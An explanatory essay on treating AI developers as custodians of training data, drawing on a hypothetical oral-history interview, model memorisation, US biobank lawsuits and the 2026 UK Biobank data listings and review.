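# Custodial duties of AI developers toward training data and the people behind it

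## Owning data and holding it for others

Custodial duties toward training data are the duties an AI developer would owe to the people behind its data if it held the data for them. Training data are the texts, images, recordings and records from which an AI system learns. Developers mostly treat this material as something they own, have licensed or may freely use, and most of the legal argument is made in those terms. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. The custodial view starts from the older idea of a custodian, someone who holds a thing for others and must keep, use and account for it on terms that protect them, as cloakrooms, archives and pension funds do. No general law makes AI developers custodians in this sense, though librarians, indigenous organisations, regulators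 and a few developers have put parts of the idea into practice.

Suppose a retired nurse records an interview for a university's oral history project. She talks about the hospital where she worked, a colleague's drinking, and her late sister's illness. The university puts the recording and a transcript online. A year later, an AI developer's crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, saves the transcript along with millions of other pages. The developer then adds the transcript to a training set.

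The nurse is a made-up example, but this kind of copying is common. *Can Archives Remain Open in the Age of AI?* (Martinez, 2026) describes AI bots overwhelming digital archives while archivists try to protect their collections without shutting the public out. Developers also get recorded speech from other sources. In 2024 the news outlet Proof News found that Anthropic, Nvidia, Apple, Salesforce and others had used a dataset of subtitles from 173,536 YouTube videos. TechRadar's *Investigation finds companies are training AI models with YouTube content without permission* reports that the dataset included transcripts of deleted videos, and in one case the words of a creator who had since removed their whole online presence.

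If the developer is treated as the owner of its copy of the interview, the main question is whether it got the copy lawfully, by licence or under an exception such as fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. If it did, it may keep the transcript, train on it, sell it or delete it. Lawful acquisition settles much less if the developer is treated as a custodian. It then also matters for what purpose the nurse gave the interview and who else can read the copy. If she asks the university to close the interview next year, there is the further question of whether anyone tells the developer and whether it must do anything.

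The nurse has some standing to ask. The Oral History Association's *OHA Statement on Ethics* (2018) treats the narrator as the original recording's copyright holder and tells interviewers not to publish without her formal authorisation. She may delete or redact passages, keep the interview closed until a set date, or refuse to release it at all. But the statement also asks interviewers to warn narrators that any number of people may use an accessible interview in any number of ways, so a developer could fairly reply that she had notice. Its examples of such uses include museum exhibits, plays and ballet, but not machine learning. Some archivists would rather not rely on such a warning. Douglas Boyd, who directs the oral history centre at the University of Kentucky, designed SpeakEZ as a closed system so that no interview feeds machine learning behind the scenes, according to the association's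 *Author Interview* (2026) with him.

### What an owner has

Lawyers and philosophers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights to use a thing, exclude others from it, profit from it, transfer it and destroy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) traces this view to A. M. Honoré's work of 1961 and adds that the rights in the bundle vary from case to case. A private owner is distinguished by her freedom to decide for herself without owing anyone an explanation. In the encyclopedia's example, Jennifer owns a steel factory and may close it in her own interest, however badly the closure affects her workers and the town.

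With data, it is more useful to think of ownership as a bundle of rights than as a relation between a person and a thing, because the rights are so easily separated. Some theorists object that dividing property into separate rights hides what matters about it, and they may be right about a factory or a pen.

Many theorists regard exclusion as the key right of ownership. If someone takes the nurse's pen, she loses it, but she still has her transcript after a crawler copies it. So does the university, and so perhaps do a web archive and several rival developers. Copies cost almost nothing, and one person's use of a text leaves it intact for everybody else. The nurse has lost her say over where her words go, and a right designed to protect possession protects that rather poorly. Transfer has a similar problem, because a developer can sell its copy while the other holders keep theirs.

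It can also be hard to tell whose data it is. The interview is the nurse's account, but it also describes her colleague and her sister. Ownership is even less clear for records from a whole community. Terrastories, a mapping app described in the Open Data Institute's *Responsible data stewardship*, grew out of the Amazon Conservation Team's fieldwork on oral histories. A single point on its map can carry geographical, historical and spiritual information, so it is hard to name one owner. Researchers who study web data have the same problem. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of consent in image datasets, calls tracing ownership on the internet "extremely difficult". It settles for treating whoever embeds an image on a page as its owner, a rule that would make the university the owner of the interview.

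Ownership also gradually becomes custody as restrictions accumulate. The encyclopedia gives the example of a historic building whose owner may run it as a shop or a hotel but may not knock it down. She still owns it, but with enough restrictions she would be an owner in name only, a steward who carries out other people's decisions. A developer can therefore keep its title to a dataset and still owe duties about it. The dispute is over which rights in the bundle it should be free to exercise for its own benefit.

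### Four older ways of holding things

Bailment is possession of another person's goods, with a duty to take care of them and usually to return them. A dry cleaner is a bailee because you still own the coat you leave there, and the cleaner must take care of it and give it back.

A trust goes further, because the trustee becomes the legal owner of the property. The trustee holds it for beneficiaries or for a stated purpose and may have full power to sell or invest it, but the gains belong to the beneficiaries or go to the purpose.

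Fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally for another person, without conflicts of interest or unauthorised profit. Trustees owe it, as do lawyers to their clients and directors to their companies. It can exist even when nobody has handed over any property.

Stewardship has no settled legal meaning, and nobody can sue on the word alone. In ordinary use it means carefully managing something on behalf of others, often including people who come later.

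Custodianship draws on each of these ideas. Bailment contributes a duty of care and the principle that possession is not ownership. Trust law shows that one person can hold legal title while another is entitled to the benefit, so buying a dataset does not settle whose interests it should serve. Fiduciary law adds a duty of loyalty, and stewardship adds concern for the long term. None of these ideas fits training data completely. A dry cleaner can give back a coat, but returning a copy of a file achieves nothing if the developer keeps another. A developer that sells products built on the nurse's words also has a conflict of interest from the start, and a strict fiduciary rule would forbid the business unless she agreed to it.

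A more basic objection is that the nurse never handed the developer anything, so it is unclear how the developer could be holding her interview for her. The law of physical property offers a partial answer, because it allows custody to begin without an agreement. Someone who finds a lost watch and takes charge of it owes the owner reasonable care, and courts sometimes impose a trust on a person who obtained property wrongly. These are analogies, and a court might well refuse to extend them to a web page that anyone can read.

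Eaves's doctoral thesis, *Trust-brokerage systems for the Internet* (2001), was an early attempt to define roles for handling data. It dealt with giving doctors access to each other's patient records over the web, and it separated the subjects of records, the custodians who decide on the subjects' behalf who may see the records, the owners of the databases, and the "accessors" who read them. Custodians set the policy and database owners carry it out, though one person often does both. Accessors who copy records, add their own interpretation and republish the result become custodians themselves. A developer does something similar with a crawled page. Eaves also saw that accessors are a weak point, because they stand outside the system and nobody has a practical way to control what they do.

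Recent writers on data policy have mostly taken up stewardship. In *Living well with data*, which The Living Library excerpts, Reema Patel lists ten "mental models" of data governance, among them ownership, control, protection, sovereignty, colonialism and stewardship, and argues that the model people use determines which problems they notice and which remedies seem possible. Patel's subtitle calls stewardship "a just and viable paradigm". The point about framing is persuasive, as the nurse's case suggests. Against current models, Patel cites public distrust, biased datasets and repeated governance failures. These show that something is wrong, but not that stewards would do better.

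Proposals for data stewardship differ on what the steward is for. In 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed a participatory kind, in which people help to shape and sometimes govern the use of their own data. Other proposals respond to the worry that too little data gets used. Verhulst (2026), in *The Case for Strategic Data Stewardship*, warns of a "data winter" in which trusted routes to reuse are shrinking, partly because of the race to train AI systems, and judges compliance and internal control necessary but insufficient. *Data Stewardship Decoded* (2025) gives stewards the job of curating datasets, checking compliance and supporting AI innovation. A steward of this second kind could approve training on the nurse's interview without asking her, as long as the use was responsible. Calling a developer a "custodian" is therefore a stronger claim than calling it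 a steward, because it suggests that the developer holds the data on someone else's terms.

### How an interview becomes part of a model

The developer first collects material through crawlers, purchases and licences, or from its own users, copying it each time. Software and people then remove spam, duplicates, broken text and some personal or offensive material. They might discard the nurse's transcript at this stage, or strip the header containing her name and the university's conditions of use. If they strip the header, the text stays in the dataset without its provenance, the documented history of where a record came from and who has held it.

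The developer then trains a language model, which is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Software shows the model a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every possible token, which may be only part of a word). The software then calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next word. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01 and about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. The software works out how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this process over trillions of words produces a model that writes fluent text.

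A developer cannot return the interview from a trained model the way a cleaner returns a coat, because training on the transcript changed a great many weights by tiny amounts, and millions of other documents changed the same weights before and after it. The interview is not stored in any one place in the model from which an engineer could remove it. But the developer can find the copy in the training set and restrict access to it, delete it or send it back. Arguments about custody go wrong when they treat the file and the model as the same thing.

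*Memory Without Origin* (Lo, 2026), a paper on archives and AI by the University of Virginia's librarian, uses almost the same example. Lo argues that a researcher who reads an oral history transcript gains access to a collection, while a company that absorbs the transcript into model weights permanently changes the archive's relationship with it. Lo adds that nothing the institution does later can take the material out. That is true for the archive, which does not control the model, but the developer can delete the model, train a new one at great cost without the interview, or attempt unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never used certain data.

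A model sometimes keeps a document in recoverable form, which engineers call memorisation. A common test, described in the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), is to give the model the opening of a training text and see whether it continues word for word. Repetition in the training data makes memorisation more likely, so a famous song lyric copied across thousands of pages is at greater risk than one nurse's transcript. Not every verbatim output counts as extraction. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the example of a "parrot" prompt, which supplies a passage and asks the model to repeat it. The model does about as well with passages it never trained on, so success is not evidence that it trained on the passage. For an output to count as extraction, the model must produce it with a probability high enough to indicate memorisation.

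Courts have split on whether a model legally holds copies of the works it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper recount that a Munich court held in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, while the English High Court held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. American courts have yet to decide. Lemley and Cooper expect them to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract, a result they call unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, though not currently.) The answer also matters for custody, because if a model holds a recoverable copy of the interview, the developer still has the nurse's words after it deletes the file, and passes them on whenever it releases the weights.

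### The people behind the data

Data subjects are the living people whom data describes. The nurse is one, and so is her colleague, who never agreed to an interview. Data protection law in the UK and the EU generally does not cover the dead, so her late sister is not a data subject.

Data contributors are the people and communities that data or works come from, whether they gave the material knowingly or someone took it. They include authors, photographers and interviewees. Their interests can conflict with those of data subjects. For example, a nurse who tells her story may want to be named in it, while a colleague she mentions may want his name left out.

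A community can have a stake in data that no single member holds. If forty nurses from the same town give interviews, the interviews together reveal things about the town that no nurse could consent to share alone. Lo cites the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, under which communities have rights over their records regardless of copyright or who owns the archive.

Data workers are people paid to write, label, rank or filter data for AI systems. They create some of the data and see much of the rest. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats can include sensitive personal information. A developer in that position holds users' private information and also employs, directly or through contractors, the people who read it. It can treat one group well and still fail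 the other.

### Controllers and custodians

Under data protection law, the controller of personal data is whoever decides why and how it is processed, and a processor handles it on a controller's instructions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, consulted in August 2024 on how these roles apply to generative AI. It holds that an organisation's role depends on what happens in practice, whatever a contract may say. Developers who responded accepted that they are controllers while they build a model but resisted being classed as controllers for processing that happens once clients deploy it. Some respondents also suggested that a developer using a client's data to improve its own models is only a processor, since the client benefits too. The ICO rejected this because a developer that processes data for its own purposes is a controller.

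A company can be both a controller and a custodian, but the roles differ in who sets the purpose. Data protection law treats whoever has power over the data as its controller and attaches duties to that role. Within those duties, a controller can choose its own purpose, including profit, while a custodian must follow the purpose set by the terms on which it holds the data. A processor is more like a custodian in this respect, but its instructions come from a paying client, never from the people behind the data. Data protection law also covers only personal data, so a novel or a recording of people long dead may fall outside it.

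### What a custodian would owe

Four duties recur wherever people hold data for others. One is a purpose limit, which forbids using data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one. The nurse spoke for the sake of history, and a historian's search tool would clearly fit that purpose. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to judge because it has no single purpose to compare with hers.

Safekeeping means protecting the data from loss, theft and misuse. Eaves distinguished *secure* access, which keeps outsiders out, from *safe* access, which stops people who are allowed in from using the data indiscriminately. A developer with excellent passwords can still fail to provide safe access, for example by letting staff browse transcripts out of curiosity. If its model has memorised the interview, safekeeping has to cover the weights too.

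Accountability is the duty to record what one holds and does, to tell the people concerned, and to answer for it. Eaves proposed that custodians tell subjects which classes of people had seen their records and how much each class had seen. AI developers can do this only in part for training. Lo points out that they can already log which materials enter a training set, but that tracing an output through the weights to a particular document gives only probabilistic approximations. A developer could therefore tell the nurse that it trained on her interview, but could not reliably tell her which of its model's answers were influenced by it.

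Benefit sharing returns part of the gains from a resource to those who supplied it, as money or in another form such as free access to a tool or support for the archive. Unlike purpose limits, security and accountability, it is not among the principles of UK and EU data protection law, and of the custodial duties it goes furthest beyond existing rules. Payments to individuals could also be very small. If a developer split a billion dollars evenly across ten billion documents, the supplier of each document would receive ten cents.

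A duty is also of little use unless somebody can enforce it, and in the nurse's case the possible claims belong to different people. She could sue for copyright infringement if she kept the copyright and can show that the developer copied the interview without a defence such as fair use. Her colleague could complain to a data protection regulator about what the transcript reveals. The university might rely on its terms of use, if they bound the crawler's operator. The town and the sister have no obvious claim.

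## Biobanks, from lawsuits over tissue to the UK Biobank leak

Decades before language models, patients whose tissue was kept in research collections were in much the same position as the nurse. Someone else held material that came from them, used it for purposes they had not chosen, and sometimes made money from it. A biobank is an organised store of such material, usually blood, tissue or DNA, together with health information about the people it came from, which researchers can apply to use. Many biobanks now call themselves custodians, a term that caught on while American court rulings were giving patients little protection under property law.

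### Three lawsuits over tissue

John Moore began treatment for hairy-cell leukaemia, a rare blood cancer, at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1976. His doctor, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen, and Moore agreed. According to Moore's complaint, Golde already knew that the cells might be valuable and had arranged to use part of the spleen for research, but did not tell Moore. Over the next seven years Moore travelled from Seattle several times so that Golde could take blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. Golde used Moore's white blood cells to establish a cell line, a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory. The university patented the cell line in 1984, and Golde acquired rights to 75,000 shares in a biotechnology company that wanted to develop it.

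In Moore v. Regents of the University of California (1990), California's supreme court decided which of Moore's claims could go ahead if his account was true. It threw out the claim for conversion, which is the wrongful taking or use of another person's property. No court had recognised such a claim over cells used in research, and a state law already limited what patients could do with tissue after an operation. The majority also considered the patented cell line distinct from the cells taken from Moore, because Golde and a colleague had produced it by their own work. The majority worried most that allowing the claim would discourage research. A person can be liable for conversion without knowingly doing anything wrong, so Moore could have sued any laboratory that later received the cells in good faith.

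The court did let Moore sue Golde for breach of fiduciary duty. A doctor who asks for consent to a procedure must tell the patient about any research or financial interest that could affect his medical judgment. That duty came from Golde's role as Moore's doctor. The other researcher and the companies had no such relationship with him, so they owed him no disclosure of their own.

Justice Mosk, who dissented, doubted that the duty to disclose was worth much. Moore would have to show that a reasonable patient who knew the truth would have refused the operation, and people with leukaemia rarely turn down treatment they need. The duty also let a patient refuse consent, but didn't entitle him to a share of the proceeds if he gave it. Justice Broussard pointed out that, under the majority's view of property, the university could have sued for conversion if a rival had stolen Moore's cells from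 its laboratory, although Moore could not.

The second case began in 1987, when Daniel Greenberg asked the scientist Reuben Matalon to help find the gene for Canavan disease. Greenberg's children had the disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. He and other families gave Matalon blood, urine, tissue and money, and helped build a register of affected families. Matalon's team found the gene in 1993. His employer, Miami Children's Hospital, patented it and began charging royalties for genetic tests, which the families had expected to be cheap and easy to get.

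In Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital Research Institute (2003), a federal judge in Florida dismissed almost all the claims by the families and their charities. He held that the duty to disclose financial interests did not cover researchers who were not treating the donors, and thought extending it to them would be unworkable. He found no fiduciary duty because the families had not shown that the researchers accepted one. The conversion claim failed because the families had given the tissue voluntarily, without expecting it back.

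The families' claim for unjust enrichment survived. Such a claim requires that the plaintiff gave the defendant a benefit, that the defendant knowingly accepted it, and that keeping it without paying would be unfair. The families had put years of work and a good deal of money into what looked like a joint project, and the judge thought this went beyond ordinary donation. The two sides settled later that year, so no court decided what the families' contribution was worth. The hospital went on licensing the test for royalties but let scientists searching for a cure use the gene free of charge.

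In the third case, the donors tried to move their samples. William Catalona, a surgeon and prostate cancer researcher, had helped Washington University in St Louis build a large collection of blood and tissue. When he left for another university in 2003, he asked the donors to sign a form releasing their samples to him. About 6,000 signed. Washington University went to court to establish that it owned the samples.

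A federal appeals court agreed in Washington University v. Catalona (2007) that the university owned the samples. Under Missouri law a gift requires an intention to give, delivery and acceptance, and the judges found all three. The consent forms carried the university's name and described the contribution as a donation. The university stored the samples, paid for their upkeep and controlled access to them. Contributors could stop taking part, and could sometimes have their samples destroyed, but they had no right to take them back or send them elsewhere. Six thousand people had said in writing where they wanted their samples to go, but this did not change the outcome. The ruling left open most of the university's duties to the contributors.

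### Custodianship and the charitable trust

Biobank managers and funders needed an account of their responsibilities that did not depend on settling who owned the samples. The US National Cancer Institute used the term "custodianship" in its guidance on sample collections. *Qualitative study on custodianship of human biological material and data* (Verlinden, Nys and colleagues, 2016) uses a slightly adapted version of the institute's definition, a "caretaking responsibility" that begins with planning, before anyone collects a sample, and lasts until researchers have published their results. A biobank custodian therefore already has to consider the donor when it writes the consent form.

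The consent form sets most of the terms on which a biobank holds its material. Because nobody can list in advance every study that might use a sample, biobanks often ask for broad consent, which is permission for a general category of research. *Ethical aspects of human biobanks* (Budimir, Polašek et al., 2011) reviewed 154 articles and found that most authors who wrote about broad consent accepted it if the research was important, privacy was protected as strongly as possible, donors could withdraw at any time, and an ethics board approved every new study. Critics object that people cannot give informed consent to studies nobody has thought of yet. About half of the reviewed articles dealt with consent, while only a few discussed ownership or benefit sharing.

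A biobank sets up an access committee to rule on researchers' requests. The committee checks that a proposed study fits the donors' consent and that the biobank can spare the material. A custodian's committee is supposed to apply published criteria and explain its decisions, whereas an owner could turn down a request for any reason or none.

In the New England Journal of Medicine in 2003, David and Richard Winickoff proposed making biobanks charitable trusts, a firmer arrangement than a custodian's promise. Donors would formally transfer their tissue to trustees, who would have to hold it for medical research that benefits the public. Hospitals were then forming partnerships with private companies to build collections, and a trust would prevent a company from treating a collection as an asset it could sell if it ran short of money. Donors could advise on which studies to allow. But the public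 would be the beneficiary, so donors would have no claim to profits, and the families in Greenberg would still have had to argue about unfairness. The main advantage of a trust is that an outsider can enforce it, because in the United States a state's attorney general can take the trustees of a charity to court.

To find out what custodianship involves in practice, Verlinden and colleagues interviewed 28 people between October 2013 and March 2014, 21 of them in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. They chose biobank managers, researchers who apply for samples, patient representatives, people from the drug industry, and legal, ethical and biomedical experts. The interviewers avoided words such as "rights" and "obligations" in their questions so that people would describe what they actually did.

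All the informants agreed that an access committee could decide whether samples were available and suitable, and that a custodian could forbid researchers from passing material or data to third parties. Nearly all thought that researchers must apply again before using leftover samples in a new project. They disagreed about whether the custodian should judge a study's scientific merit, and about whether leftover samples should be returned to the biobank or incinerated. Most thought a custodian could ask researchers to share their results. Two informants with legal backgrounds wanted legislation to set the access criteria and an appeal body to check how committees applied them.

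Nearly all of these rules govern dealings between the biobank and the researcher. Donors, whom the arrangement is supposed to protect, have hardly any part in it after they sign the consent form. The study included patient representatives but no donors as such, and informants who spoke of returning some of the benefits meant returning them to biobanks.

Peng, Li and Lei (2025), in *From ownership to custodianship*, argue for the custodianship model in China, whose government classed data in 2020 as a factor of production alongside land, labour and capital. Ownership fits data from human samples badly, they argue, because a genome also describes the donor's relatives and can't be changed after a leak. Donors can claim the data because it came from their bodies, biobanks because they keep and protect it, and researchers because their work and money give it most of its value. Peng and colleagues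 find some merit in each claim but reject an exclusive right for anyone. They focus instead on how to protect the data and share it responsibly, and suggest a data trust as one way to do so.

This is a better argument against exclusive ownership than for custodians, since a legislature could divide the rights among the three groups without appointing a custodian. Still, there is some evidence that ordinary people already separate ownership from having a say. *Fair Shares and Sharing Fairly* (Joly, Dalpé and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier telephone survey in Alberta, Canada, in which only 26% of respondents thought donors owned the samples in a biobank, but 53% thought donors had a continuing right to make decisions about them. At least a quarter of respondents must therefore have believed that donors can keep some control over samples they don't own.

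### Whether "custodian" is only a label

In a passage that Verlinden and colleagues quote, John Conley and colleagues called the National Cancer Institute's reliance on custodianship "less a solution than an invitation to even greater inefficiency". They thought the concept was poorly defined in law, and they said much the same about stewardship and the Winickoffs' charitable trust. Courts know roughly how to treat an owner or someone who has broken a contract. But a biobank's status as a custodian does not by itself determine whether a donor can have her sample destroyed, or what she can claim if somebody sells her data.

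The objection is weaker against the charitable trust, because courts have enforced charitable trusts for centuries, even though nobody designed them for biobanks. It is a good objection to custodianship. The best reply is that ownership also leaves a lot open. The Catalona ruling settled who owned the samples, but contributors still had to read their consent forms to find out what the university could do with them. A biobank that calls itself a custodian can write the missing rights into its consent forms, access rules and contracts, and the interviews suggest that people in the field agree on a core of them. Whether this is enough depends on how well those documents control the people who handle the data, and on who acts when the documents fail.

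### The terms on which UK Biobank holds its data

UK Biobank is a charity that recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions about their health and habits, gave blood and other samples, and let the charity follow their medical records. They agreed that researchers anywhere, academic or commercial, could use the data for health-related research in the public interest. UK Biobank's founding ethics framework of 2007 makes it the legal owner of the samples and the database, but commits it to act as their steward and not to exercise some of an owner's rights, such as the right to sell the samples.

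UK Biobank de-identifies the data it gives researchers. It removes names, addresses, exact dates of birth and health service numbers, and identifies each person by a code instead. It gives locations only to the nearest kilometre, or ten kilometres in thinly populated areas, and blurs the faces in brain scans.

Before it gets any data, a research institution must sign UK Biobank's standard material transfer agreement, which it cannot negotiate. It may use the data only for the approved project, usually for three years. It may not sell the data or pass them to anyone unauthorised, and it must delete them when the project ends, which UK Biobank may audit. It must also report every year, publish its findings and return its results so that other researchers can use them. UK Biobank staff check applicants' backgrounds and compare publications with the approved project.

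On paper, the contract covers most of what a custodian would owe. It limits the purposes for which the data can be used, says a good deal about safekeeping, and provides a modest form of benefit sharing through published results. But the participants are not parties to it, so if a hospital breaks it, they depend on UK Biobank to respond.

### The listings of April 2026

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that somebody was offering its participants' data on Xianyu, Alibaba's consumer marketplace. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download. Three appeared to offer records of individual people, and one of those described tables that covered all 500,000 participants and included coded diagnoses.

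These details come from the review UK Biobank (2026) published in June. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reports that a minister told Parliament the records might include each person's age, gender, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, habits, and test results from their samples. Participants' whole genome sequences had never been downloadable, and the review describes the exported data as tables, so The Next Web's headline, *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba*, goes further than the evidence.

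UK Biobank traced the material by comparing screenshots and samples with its own records. In one case, the codes in a screenshot alone identified the project that had received them. UK Biobank linked the first listing to the Second Xiangya Hospital, where a postgraduate student outside the project had used a colleague's login. A temporary employee at Tongji Hospital had done much the same. The evidence on the remaining listing conflicted. A screenshot pointed to a project that Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital ran with the China-Japan Union Hospital, but a dataset linked to the listing had gone to a different project, at a hospital in Shanghai. UK Biobank banned the four named hospitals. It warns that much of its account relies on what the institutions told it, which it had little means of checking.

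UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. But a contractor working for it obtained one dataset of participants' records, which confirmed that the offers were real.

The data got out because the software did not fully enforce the rule against downloading participants' records. Since 2024 UK Biobank had required nearly all researchers to work on its own cloud platform, and had marked its data files so that users could not download them. Users could still download their results, which they need for publication, but nobody checked that a file of results contained only results. A person with a login could alter a table of participants' records, save it as results and download it. The company that runs the platform looked for suspicious downloads only after they had happened, and UK Biobank's own monitoring missed the listings. An independent expert who advised the review thought the charity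 might never have known about them without the email.

UK data services have long had a way to prevent this. *Trust without safeguards*, a commentary from the BMJ's publisher, explains that mature services separate access to data from the release of outputs, because researchers are not experts in what a table of results might disclose. A second person checks each file before it leaves. UK Biobank had decided to automate this check, estimating that doing it by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. It had also agreed with NHS England and the government in 2025 not to add family doctors' records to the platform until the checks were in place. The people responsible for those records had therefore secured a protection that the volunteers' existing data did not yet have.

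### Suspension, referral and review

UK Biobank notified the ICO on 17 April and the government on 20 April, and its full board heard the next day. On 23 April, UK Biobank closed the platform to all researchers, ended running analyses and notified more than 28,000 people. The same day, the chief executive apologised to participants in a letter, *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, and promised a limit on the size of exported files, daily monitoring of exports and a "comprehensive and forensic" investigation led by the board.

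UK Biobank had agreed with the government not to tell participants about the leak until a minister had spoken in Parliament, so many heard about it on the news. The charity then took until 7 May to send about 313,000 emails and 112,000 letters. It staggered the emails to keep them out of spam filters and to let its contact centre keep up with the replies. The review found that this timing was the biggest cause of participants' unhappiness. By 22 May, 276 of the roughly 425,000 people UK Biobank could contact had asked to withdraw, and 158 had confirmed.

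The board accepted the review's nine recommendations on 1 June. They include telling board members within 24 hours of a new incident, setting up a security team, auditing the deletion of old downloads and preventing any further export of individual records. The committee wanted stronger controls than the April letter had promised. At that point, UK Biobank planned to keep the platform shut until somebody could inspect outgoing files.

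BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* calls the committee independent, which overstates its distance from UK Biobank. By UK Biobank's own description, the committee consisted of three of its trustees, two outside members of its information governance committee and a cyber security expert, with support from the charity's own lawyer. medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, a hostile account by a campaign group for patient privacy, objects that the committee interviewed seven executives and two participants in a single day and no other staff, and that its terms of reference excluded more than 500 earlier occasions on which participants' data had appeared online. The second complaint is partly unfair, since the review discusses careless posting and old copies at some length, but the review does not report how many such postings there were.

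Some scientists were happier with it. One, commenting through the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with expert opinion, praised UK Biobank for not treating every researcher as a risk and credited a "trusted custodian" with making the research possible.

### Earlier leaks and old copies

Participants' data had leaked before the listings appeared. Journals often ask researchers to publish the code behind their analyses, and some researchers uploaded the data along with it to GitHub, a website for sharing code. The Next Web reports that UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025. In March 2026 a Guardian investigation found dozens of exposures, including a file with diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. A reporter picked out one volunteer's hospital record using only the person's month and year of birth and the details of a major operation.

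UK Biobank replies that the volunteer cooperated, and that it knows of no participant identified without such cooperation. This offers limited reassurance, because someone who recognised a neighbour in a leaked file would have no reason to tell UK Biobank. The review acknowledges that little hard evidence exists on the risk of re-identification, and recommends commissioning research that takes newer AI models into account.

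UK Biobank had also faced disputes over what its data was used for. The BMJ editorial *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports that in 2024 a group promoting racist pseudoscience was caught on film claiming to have the data. UK Biobank disputed the Guardian's report and said that one of the people involved had a history of claiming to have access while still trying to get it.

A larger problem is the data already on researchers' own computers. From 2012 to 2024, UK Biobank let researchers download de-identified records, and more than 4,000 projects did so. About 700 institutions whose contracts have expired have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. Around 1,200 unfinished projects still held downloads in April 2026, and about 200 institutions have exemptions from the newer rule. Closing the platform does not remove any of these copies. The PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank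 data exposure should mean* points out that once data leave a controlled environment, people can copy and combine them beyond the reach of technical controls. UK Biobank can ask for a certificate of deletion and audit some of the institutions, but it cannot prove that a copy no longer exists.

### Reopening, and who could make UK Biobank answer

*UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), a notice to researchers, announced a phased reopening from September, with no downloads at first. Manual checks on outgoing results would follow later in the year and automated ones by early 2027. Institutions would regain access only if they had met their obligations on training, reporting and deletion, which gave the 700 a reason to reply. In mid-September, researchers were still asking for a date. In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report, described a staged reopening with stricter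 vetting of researchers and their institutions. The University of Manchester Research IT's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for an event on 16 December, also mentions a staged reopening.

The ICO, one of several bodies with some authority over UK Biobank, could investigate it under data protection law and asked it questions. A separate ICO team began looking at whether a third party had committed a crime by obtaining or disclosing personal data without permission. medConfidential notes that this offence exists only for personal data, which is in tension with the reassurance that nothing in the files identified anybody. The review records no finding from either enquiry.

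The charity regulator and the research ethics committee that approves UK Biobank's work also received reports. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data*, rigorous vetting of researchers is a condition of that approval, which was due for review in April 2026 until UK Biobank asked for six more months. NHS England, which supplies medical records under contract, had audited the charity in March 2025. The government put pressure on UK Biobank by asking for the platform to close, but *UK Biobank* (Merron, 2026), a health minister's written answer to Parliament, describes the charity as operationally independent. In July, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) set out what the government expects of organisations that give approved users access to genomic data.

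All these bodies had some power over UK Biobank, but none found the listings. Participants could complain to the ICO, advise through a participants' group, or leave. A participant who leaves can have UK Biobank stop using her data in future research, but leaving does not bring back copies already taken.

Conley's objection therefore looks half right. UK Biobank relied on institutions to keep their promises and had few ways of checking whether they did. Vagueness was not the problem, because it had defined its terms in detail. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, similarly argues that oversight should continue after a committee has approved access, with some institution accountable for what then happens to the data. The custodianship definition had always said that the duty lasts until publication, but in practice most of the effort went into deciding whom to give access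 to.

### What an AI developer could and could not borrow

A researcher could get model weights past the rule that failed at UK Biobank by presenting them as the result of an analysis. The UK Biobank review warns of a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. A biobank that lets researchers take out trained models may therefore also be releasing records, and would need to test the weights for memorised data first. The same applies to an AI developer that publishes its weights.

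Developers also share data with contractors who label it, cloud companies that store it and other laboratories that want to study it. Contracts with these recipients help, but UK Biobank's experience suggests also keeping the data in one place and inspecting what recipients take out. If copies must be sent out, the codes in the Xianyu screenshot suggest an easy precaution, which is to give each recipient a slightly different version of the dataset so that a leaked copy can be traced to the recipient it came from.

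Developers would find it much harder to copy a biobank's relationship with its donors. UK Biobank's participants volunteered after reading an information leaflet, agreed to a purpose and received promises that they can now cite against the charity. The nurse gave her interview to a university and received no promise from the developer whose crawler copied it. The developer cannot use the reasoning in Greenberg and Catalona against her, because she never donated anything to it. But she also has no consent form to hold it to, so any purpose limit has to come from the university's terms, legislation or a voluntary commitment by the developer. Even for volunteers, the purpose can be hard to define, as later disputes over training AI on health records have shown.

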